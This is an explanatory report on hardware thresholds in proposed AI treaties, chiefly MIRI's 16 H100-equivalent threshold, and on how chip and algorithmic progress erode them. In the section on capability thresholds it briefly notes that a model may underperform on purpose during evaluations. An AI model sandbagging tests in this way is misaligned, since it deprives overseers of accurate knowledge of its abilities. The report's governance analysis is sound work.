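# Revising the hardware thresholds of an AI treaty as chips and algorithms improve

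## What hardware threshold would an AI treaty set, and what would it cover?

Several groups have drafted international treaties that would restrict the training of highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers train such systems on large collections of specialised chips, so some drafts would require anyone holding more than a set amount of computing hardware to declare it and accept inspection. That amount is the hardware threshold. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips get faster and developers learn to train the same system with less computing, so a treaty meant to last needs a way to revise it.

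The most detailed draft came in November 2025 from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. No government has adopted it or anything like it. The conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the political will is missing. Any such treaty would need the consent of the United States and China, which have so far reached only two narrower understandings, neither of which limits the hardware anyone may hold. In September they agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence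 dialogue and incident channel*). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the two presidents also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Training compute and hardware speed

To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Because this total is a fair guide to what the finished model can do, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, bases its proposal on limiting it. According to an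 estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) as of 2025, the first of them being GPT-4.

FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second, whereas FLOP counts total operations. They are related as speed is to distance, so a slow set of chips can reach any total if it runs long enough. A limit on training is therefore set in FLOP, while a limit on hardware is usually set in FLOP/s.

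AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that training requires. Their speed is usually measured against NVIDIA's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An "H100-equivalent" is that much speed, whichever chips supply it. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. US export rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 scores about the same (15,824) either way.

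### Why a treaty would count chips

The drafters want to limit dangerous abilities, and the natural rule would limit them directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can measure a model's abilities until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the reasons. A model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The largest openly released ones are about a terabyte, and a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Training a model may also take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it, so a treaty that waited for the model to exist would have to police every small cluster that could run it.

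A developer can estimate training compute before starting a run, which is an advantage, but the total number of operations leaves no trace that an inspector could find if the developer didn't disclose the run. Chips are easier to find because they sit in buildings, draw power, and come from very few places. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspectorate that knows who has how many chips can also work out the largest training run each of them could carry out in a given time.

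Counting chips is an imprecise way to limit dangerous AI, as MIRI acknowledges, because training compute tracks ability only roughly. Better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model with fewer operations, and further training or longer running time can add abilities afterwards. The case for counting chips is that the alternatives are worse, at least while the most capable models still take large clusters to train.

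### The MIRI draft

The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Existing models may stay in use, including those made with more than 10^24 FLOP, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

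These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released 2025 models that were near but not at the frontier, took about 4 and 5 times 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively, by MIRI's figures. A training run at the legal maximum would cost around a million dollars. MIRI deliberately set the limits below the frontier to leave a margin for error.

The hardware threshold is meant to make the training limits enforceable. It applies to what the draft calls a covered chip cluster. The definition specifies how much hardware is covered and what counts as one cluster.

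A cluster falls under the treaty if its chips together exceed 16 H100-equivalents in either speed or memory. The speed threshold is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or a TPP of 253,184. The memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes, sixteen times the 80 gigabytes attached to one H100. The first version counted only speed, which left room for an evader to spread one training run over many small sites, each just under the threshold and linked by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports the addition of the memory test, and estimates from simulations that it would force such an evader to run five times as many sites at nearly double the cost.

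Chips belong to one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between their separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a job together. Twenty-five gigabits per second is faster than almost any home internet connection and much slower than the links data centres use between AI chips.

Because the wording is "greater than 16", two standard servers with eight H100s each are not covered, but adding a third in the same building means all three are. The draft's list of covered hardware also includes a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 (a cabinet-sized server), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. The draft exempts no type of chip because Scher and colleagues found no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. Any hardware that someone could configure for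 AI counts once it is fast enough.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. It estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an owner would need roughly 50 to 160 ordinary PCs in one place to reach the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so sixteen is less than a millionth of the total.

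Once the treaty takes effect, governments have 120 days to find every covered cluster, list its chips by location, type and serial number, and house it in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the expert agency the draft would create. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors then monitor what the chips are doing, and the operator must switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors cannot determine. Owners can keep their chips. A large data centre stays where it is, with monitoring added, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Chips below the threshold can stay where they are, provided nobody pools them, rotates them between sites to escape monitoring, or uses them for forbidden training.

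### From 16 chips to the training limits

The draft's commentary connects the two kinds of threshold by calculating how long 16 H100s would take to perform 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Their nominal speed is 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and using 8-bit numbers doubles that. Because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, the commentary assumes they achieve 50% of their nominal speed, which it calls realistic but optimistic. This cancels the doubling, leaving 1.58 × 10^16 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days and 10^24 takes about two years.

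The draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations, so an 8-bit operation counts in full towards the limits. Someone who trained with 16-bit numbers instead would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the higher one.

The same sum for larger clusters, on the generous assumption that they lose no speed to coordination, shows what the threshold is there to catch:

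| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Under the hardware threshold, someone with sixteen unregistered H100s could still train a model in a week that should have been monitored. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training at that scale is probably harmless with the algorithms of 2025. The threshold does make the forbidden runs impractically slow outside monitored facilities. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be discovered before it finished. This is a weaker assurance than making such runs physically impossible, and it depends on 10^24 FLOP remaining roughly the point where danger might begin.

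### Other proposals with a hardware threshold

The treaty most similar to the MIRI draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, 120-day period and training limits, but no memory test. According to one of its notes, sixteen is twice the number the book gives as clearly safe.

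Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four with numerical thresholds, three of which include one for hardware. One of the three is MIRI's, and the other two set much higher thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s and forbid anything above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would do the same at 10^18 and 10^20. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the licensing thresholds equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and the bans about 10,000 and 100,000. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would allow a cluster of any size if inspectors can see what it does.

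MIRI's hardware threshold is the strictest of the three in number of chips, but the loosest relative to its proposal's own ban on training. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan prohibit only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. On the assumptions used above, the largest unlicensed cluster would need over 300 years to reach the training limit under *A Narrow Path* and about 32 years under Aguirre's plan. The largest unmonitored cluster under the MIRI draft would reach MIRI's lower limit in two years. It is therefore hard to judge how much protection a hardware threshold gives without knowing the training limit that goes with it.

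The thousandfold gap between the training bans reflects how little anyone knows about how much training computation is dangerous. MIRI writes that nobody can say how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI able to do AI research by itself, and that adopting its figures would mean gambling that 10^24 operations are too few. Its team calls the numbers guesses and says many would need further study and revision before they became final. The draft lets the Coalition Technical Body change them later, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

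## How do faster chips and better algorithms each wear out a fixed threshold?

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents reflects the chips and algorithms of 2025. As chips get faster and cheaper, ordinary equipment exceeds the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, because as algorithms improve, people can train more capable models on hardware that stays below it.

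### Faster and cheaper chips

An H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of computing speed, so a newer chip counts as several. By NVIDIA's specifications, a B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. Seven B200s fall just short of the MIRI threshold and eight exceed it. NVIDIA sells them in servers of eight, so one standard server is now a covered cluster, whereas it took three H100 servers before. Four chips from the next generation, Rubin, are enough, since each performs about 4,000 trillion operations per second.

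The threshold stays equally strict as chips improve. A cluster of exactly 16 H100-equivalents does the same amount of arithmetic in a week whether it contains sixteen old chips or four new ones. (A limit on the number of chips would loosen, because sixteen Rubins have the speed of about 65 H100s.) But more buyers can afford that much speed as its price falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses Moore's law as a yardstick for hardware, a 32-fold gain over ten years, or a doubling every two. If the price of a given speed fell at that pace, 16 H100-equivalents would drop from $500,000 in 2025 to about $250,000 in 2027, $125,000 in 2029 and $16,000 in 2035. By then many small firms would own a covered cluster. They would have to declare it, and inspectors would have to watch it, although it could do no more arithmetic than the university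 cluster of 2025.

The unit protects the threshold only if new chips improve equally at every number length, and they don't. Rubin runs about 4.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while the H100 runs twice as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply on the forum LessWrong to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. The MIRI draft's two versions of its speed threshold, in 16-bit speed and in TPP, therefore agree for the H100 but not for Rubin. Three Rubin chips equal about 12 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, which is under the threshold, but their 8-bit TPP is about 420,000, far over the limit of 253,184. In 8-bit training they would be roughly 1.7 times as fast as sixteen H100s. A treaty that used only the 16-bit figure would therefore become looser as such chips spread, even if nobody amended it.

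### Better algorithms and the rule for keeping pace

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Suppose it improves by a factor of g each year. A cluster with speed T, running for a time t and achieving a fraction u of its nominal speed, performs u × T × t operations. After y years of progress, those operations accomplish what u × T × t × g^y would have accomplished at the start. To keep this equal to what the original threshold T0 allowed, which was u × T0 × t, the threshold has to fall:

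**T(y) = T0 / g^y**

With T0 = 16 and g = 3, the threshold should be 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year and 1.8 after two. It reaches a single H100 after about two and a half years (the logarithm of 16 divided by the logarithm of 3). Scher and colleagues give the same rule: if efficiency triples each year, the cluster size that inspectors must monitor falls by a factor of three each year. If the threshold stays at 16 instead, the week of unmonitored training that the MIRI draft allows, about 10^22 FLOP, can produce a more capable model every year. After two years at g = 3, it produces a model that would have taken 9 × 10^22 FLOP at the start.

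The rule assumes that people run their clusters for the same length of time and keep the chips equally busy. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some software advances shorten training without reducing the number of operations, and these would raise u. But the draft's commentary already assumes that chips achieve half their nominal speed, so perfect software could at most double the useful output.

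Faster chips call for a higher threshold and better algorithms for a lower one, but the two cannot offset each other because they cause different problems. Faster chips bring owners of little hardware under the treaty, while better algorithms let an evader do more with the computing allowed below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 32 would spare the owner of one new server but double the computing available to someone evading the treaty. Lowering it to 5.3, as the rule requires after a year at g = 3, would cover anyone with three B200s.

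Both trends also bring the threshold a treaty needs closer to the computing power of an ordinary PC. MIRI estimates that 16 H100-equivalents match roughly 50 to 160 consumer PCs. If the threshold fell threefold a year while PCs improved at the pace of Moore's law, that margin would shrink by a factor of about 4.2 a year, and the threshold would fall to the level of a single PC in about three years.

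### How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve depend a good deal on what is measured. In image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. MIRI's threefold annual rate comes from this estimate. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that teaches it to reason or use tools.

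Ho and several new co-authors from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind later tried a broader measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Within a family of models built to the same recipe, the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

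C = k × log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much additional compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. At those rates, the compute needed to reach the same score falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

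This estimate is very uncertain. The value of k is estimated from twelve models, and the three families separately imply yearly gains by factors of about 5, 4 and 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time, which were not always the most capable ones, and got a factor of about 9.

Neither estimate directly measures how soon somebody could reproduce an existing model with less hardware. Imitators have advantages over the first developer. They know it can be done, and they can borrow published methods or train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, but an evader would have good reason to use one.

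A simple way to measure this catching up is to choose a benchmark score, find the model that first reached it, and see how much less compute later models needed. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, scored on an index that averages ten benchmarks, the least compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year at the median score level. The weighted average across score levels was 57-fold a year. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute.

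These rates stay high even without two models that may inflate them. Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have used far more compute than their abilities required, so almost any competent successor looks like a great advance. Removing both lowers the average only from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. The variation between score levels is more worrying. The yearly gain was about 2 at some levels and nearly 30,000 at one, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to which models happen to set the record. Developers have also tuned recent models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used at run time. For these reasons, the range of 16 to 60 is probably too high, though threefold looks too low for catching up.

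The table applies the rule to each rate, starting from 16 H100-equivalents.

| Yearly gain (g) | What the estimate describes | Threshold after 1 year | Threshold after 2 years | Time to reach one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 6 | Capability scores of leading models, to 2025 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 1.5 years |
| 16 | Catching up with existing models, median | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1 year |
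| 60 | Catching up with existing models, weighted average | 0.27 | 0.004 | 8 months |

The MIRI draft is now a year old, so the one-year column applies today. If sixteen was the right threshold at the start, it should now be about five on the most cautious row and one or less on the two catch-up rows.

Which row matters depends on what the treaty is trying to prevent. If the aim is to stop people reproducing today's best models on unmonitored hardware, the catch-up rates apply, especially as the MIRI draft leaves existing models in use for others to learn from. If the aim is to prevent abilities that no model yet has, sixfold seems a more natural starting point, because there is nothing to copy. But Hernandez and Brown reason that efficiency may improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, because the work that first makes something possible counts for more than later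 efficiency gains. Nobody can measure that early progress in advance.

### Do small clusters get the full benefit?

All of these estimates use one value of g for training runs of every size, but many improvements may help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If real improvements behave like this, someone with a small cluster gains less than g implies, and the threshold can fall more slowly.

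*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) checked for this effect and judged it negligible, but Gundlach and colleagues tested it by experiment and concluded that it accounts for most of the progress. They trained small networks, removed modern features one at a time, and measured how much more compute each network then needed. Together, the features they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before 2017. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total gain to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper had estimated for roughly the same period.

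They then looked for the missing gains by comparing networks of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the LSTM that grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending that trend to 2023 training budgets gave 352-fold. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data added another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total gain came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale made up 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

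Slower algorithmic progress at small scale helps a hardware threshold only if the clusters below it are limited to small training runs, and a cluster of sixteen H100s isn't. Gundlach and colleagues' example of a scale at which algorithms improve more slowly than hardware is a training run of 10^16 FLOP. Sixteen H100s perform that many useful operations in less than a second. The 2023 budget at which they find large gains is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the same cluster completes in nine and a half days. Even with their figure of 2.1 in the rule, the threshold would fall from 16 H100s to one in under four years.

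The true rate for a cluster of fixed size could be lower than 2.1, because that figure includes the benefit developers got from moving to larger runs each year. But the networks in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and everything since 2023. Davidson thinks the effect makes little difference to the rates AI companies see internally, because they probably compare new methods with recent ones every few months rather than with the networks of a decade ago.

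*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that algorithms may favour large runs because developers, who were buying more chips every year, looked for algorithms that suited large runs. A treaty would change that incentive, since people confined to sixteen H100s would look for methods that work well at that scale. Nobody knows how much they would find, because few have had a strong reason to try.

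### Evidence from 2026

The most recent information comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

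That is still a hundred times the limit at which the MIRI draft bans training. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. To produce an equivalent model in one year, they would need a 200-fold improvement in efficiency. That would take nearly five years if efficiency improves threefold a year, three years at sixfold, just under two at 16-fold and about fifteen months at 60-fold. So a cluster at the threshold cannot produce the models of 2026 for now, but perhaps it could within the decades that the drafters want the treaty to last.

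In the forum thread, backslashN calls the figures bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than planners assumed. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, and that a developer using them would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because companies seldom publish the training compute of individual models.

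The threefold rate covers only pretraining, so it misses part of the progress. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but, as Radar Digital reports, scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in scores came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Past averages may also be too low because progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. Radar Digital also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do showed no comparable jump, and researchers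 disagree about why. Neither the index nor the loss estimate gives a new value for g, because both reflect growing compute as well as better algorithms.

AI systems now do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges from a METR investigation that the company has already passed that point. If algorithms alone improved twice as fast, g would be squared, so 3 would become 9 and 6 would become 36, and every time in the table's last column would halve. A treaty that restricted research would slow this, but until it took effect the threshold would keep losing value at whatever the current rate is.

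### Why one breakthrough can outrun the average

Progress is less even than the rule assumes. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, measured logarithmically, while most of the smaller changes they tested improved efficiency by less than 50%. A threefold yearly average can therefore reflect several years of small gains and one very large step.

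Estimates of the gain from the transformer vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* for a 7.2-fold gain, equal to about two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a 60-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and their own estimate for 2017 training runs is 77-fold. They also mention an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth up to ten times the pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run.

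To offset a 7.2-fold gain, the treaty would need to lower its threshold immediately from 16 H100-equivalents to 2.2. A 77-fold gain would require lowering it to 0.2, which is within the range of a consumer PC. If the treaty lowered its threshold threefold a year, it would take 1.8 years to offset the smaller gain and about four years to offset the larger, and ordinary progress would continue in the meantime.

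Treaty members have more time to react to faster chips than to better algorithms. A faster chip affects the threshold only as factories produce it and people buy it, and members can anticipate this if the treaty tracks chip production. A better algorithm is information, so once somebody publishes or leaks it, every cluster already below the threshold can use it, with no purchase or delivery for an inspector to notice.

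Scher and colleagues think a major innovation might come with little warning, whereas steady threefold progress would give plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable. The work on scale suggests that even the inventors might be slow to recognise such an innovation. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefit grows with compute can look unremarkable in small trials, or even worse than what it replaces, and that its benefit may not show until somebody pays to try it in a large run.

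## What should a revised threshold hold constant?

In 2025, a threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents met several aims at once. Scher and colleagues thought a cluster of that size could train only models that were probably harmless. It would need about two years to do the amount of training the treaty bans, and very few individuals owned one. As chips and algorithms improve, a threshold that still meets one of these aims will miss others. Judging whether a schedule, an index or an expert body revises the threshold well therefore requires first saying which aim the revision is supposed to protect.

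A revision could try to keep any of these constant:

- the capability of the best model anyone could train below the threshold
- the distance between that model and the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence
- the time an unmonitored cluster would need to complete a forbidden training run
- the number of owners the treaty covers

### How far the targets diverge

Suppose the threshold starts at 16 H100-equivalents and a frontier training run takes 10^26 FLOP. Over the next two years, algorithmic efficiency then triples annually and the price of computing speed halves. Frontier developers' training compute quadruples each year, the average growth since 2010 according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

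| What the revision keeps constant | Threshold after two years (H100-equivalents) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reachable below the threshold | 1.8 | Algorithms are 9 times as efficient |
| Distance to the frontier | 256 | Frontier runs are 16 times as large |
| Time to a forbidden run | 16 | The training limit has not changed |
| Number of owners covered | 32 | The same money buys twice the speed |

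In a year, sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 useful operations, or one two-hundredth of the frontier training run. Two years later, the frontier run takes 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and an evader would need 256 H100s to perform the same fraction of it in a year. Only the growth in frontier training affects this number, because evaders and leading developers both have the better algorithms. But with those algorithms, 256 H100s could do in a year what would have taken about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is about 70% of the compute used for the original frontier run. To hold evaders to what sixteen H100s could produce at the start, the treaty would have to lower the threshold to 1.8 H100s.

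Keeping evaders a constant distance behind the frontier allows a higher threshold only if the frontier keeps advancing. Under the MIRI draft, the frontier would barely move, because nobody could train above 10^24 FLOP and monitored runs could use only approved methods. Any new algorithm would then help only evaders, and keeping them the same distance behind would require the same cut to 1.8. The two targets conflict under a treaty that lets licensed developers keep advancing the frontier, as *A Narrow Path* does up to 10^27 FLOP.

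The time an evader needs depends on the training limit as well as the hardware threshold. Sixteen H100s take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP whatever algorithm they run. Holding that time constant therefore requires no change to the threshold while the limit stays the same, even though the model trained in those two years improves as algorithms do. If treaty members cut the limit to 10^23 FLOP to compensate, the same cluster would reach it in 73 days. Restoring the two years would then require lowering the threshold to 1.6 H100s.

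To keep covering the same number of owners, the threshold has to rise as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators may want to raise it, since otherwise the rules burden more and more small organisations and oversight costs more. But they note that raising a threshold for this reason means accepting more risk.

### The case for watching the frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine cheaper chips and better algorithms into one measure, the performance that a given sum spent on training will buy:

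p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into model performance. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The first, called the access effect, is that a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second, called the performance effect, is that the same budget buys a better model, including for the largest developers. The two effects are adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which describes them for training data.

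In one illustration, a large AI developer, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and a "Capability X" appears once performance passes a certain level. The large developer reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer has moved well beyond X.

That lag is the argument for a target based on distance. The leading developers discover a dangerous ability before it spreads, and they could use their stronger models to prepare, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. If this works, a given ability becomes less dangerous as the frontier advances. Heim and Koessler conclude more generally that a threshold needs to fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous.

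A lead is less useful in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues suspect that even a very capable biological model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling and further improvement brings little benefit. And if Scher and colleagues are right that a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, somebody else's better model hardly helps. Distance to the frontier seems a reasonable target to hold constant for harms such as hacking, where defenders can get ahead, but a poor one for harms that would be catastrophic even if they happened only once.

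The three-actor example also assumes that everyone gets new algorithms at the same time and uses only models they trained themselves. In practice, leading developers keep many of their methods secret, which slows evaders down. But some developers also publish finished models, which let anyone skip most of the training, and a hardware threshold aimed at training does little to prevent this.

### Why not make capability the threshold?

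A treaty cannot simply limit capability, because nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained. Under a hardware threshold, nobody inspects the clusters below it either, so no inspector would be there to test the models trained on them.

Heim and Koessler see several obstacles to evaluating even a finished model. Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a lot. Developers can choose tests that give favorable results, or a model may underperform on purpose. Outsiders checking the results may need access to company secrets. One study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a more systematic measure, a capability score derived from varied benchmarks, but this also requires a model that can be tested.

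Another candidate is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for the efficiency of the algorithms. A fixed limit on effective compute would hold capability roughly constant without revision. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers have not agreed which measure of performance should define it and a developer can calculate it reliably only after training.

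More training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each of these correlations is loose. A regulator should therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and let tests and risk assessments determine which safety measures the developer must take. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer may then try to show that it doesn't. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes a compute threshold as a trigger for scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes and cannot replace one another.

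How a threshold should be revised depends on which models it is meant to catch. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim also co-wrote, says the EU could aim to catch either the first models to reach new capabilities or every model at a given level of capability. The second aim would require lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. The study recommends the first and suggests covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It therefore proposes raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, then raising it further in line with frontier training compute, which it says grows four- to fivefold a year. It advises lowering the threshold only as a last resort, since that would bring in many older models and could overwhelm a regulator with limited staff.

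This advice suits the EU better than it would suit a treaty's hardware threshold. If a risky model falls below the EU's threshold, the Commission can still designate it on other grounds. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors routinely check only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. To detect problems in smaller clusters, the treaty would depend on informants, intelligence agencies or sales records. Because it would have little else to catch what the threshold misses, a treaty needs a lower threshold.

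### MIRI's reasons for a low number

MIRI says its thresholds should allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. This is a capability target, and in principle it allows models better than today's. Someone worried mainly about unemployment might want to stop all progress beyond the current frontier, but MIRI wants to stop superintelligence, which it hopes is still some way beyond that frontier. Because it doesn't know how far, it recommends staying below the current frontier.

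Developers can forecast some properties of a large model from small experiments, using scaling laws that relate training compute to the model's error in predicting text. MIRI doubts that these laws can identify a safe limit. It is hard to tell from prediction error what a model can actually do, and the laws assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly. If a treaty stopped that improvement, the forecasts might become good enough to use.

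MIRI also thinks existing models may be close to some dangerous abilities. When it published its reasoning, companies were already saying they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also allowed for algorithmic progress in the one or two years it expected before the treaty took effect. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard.

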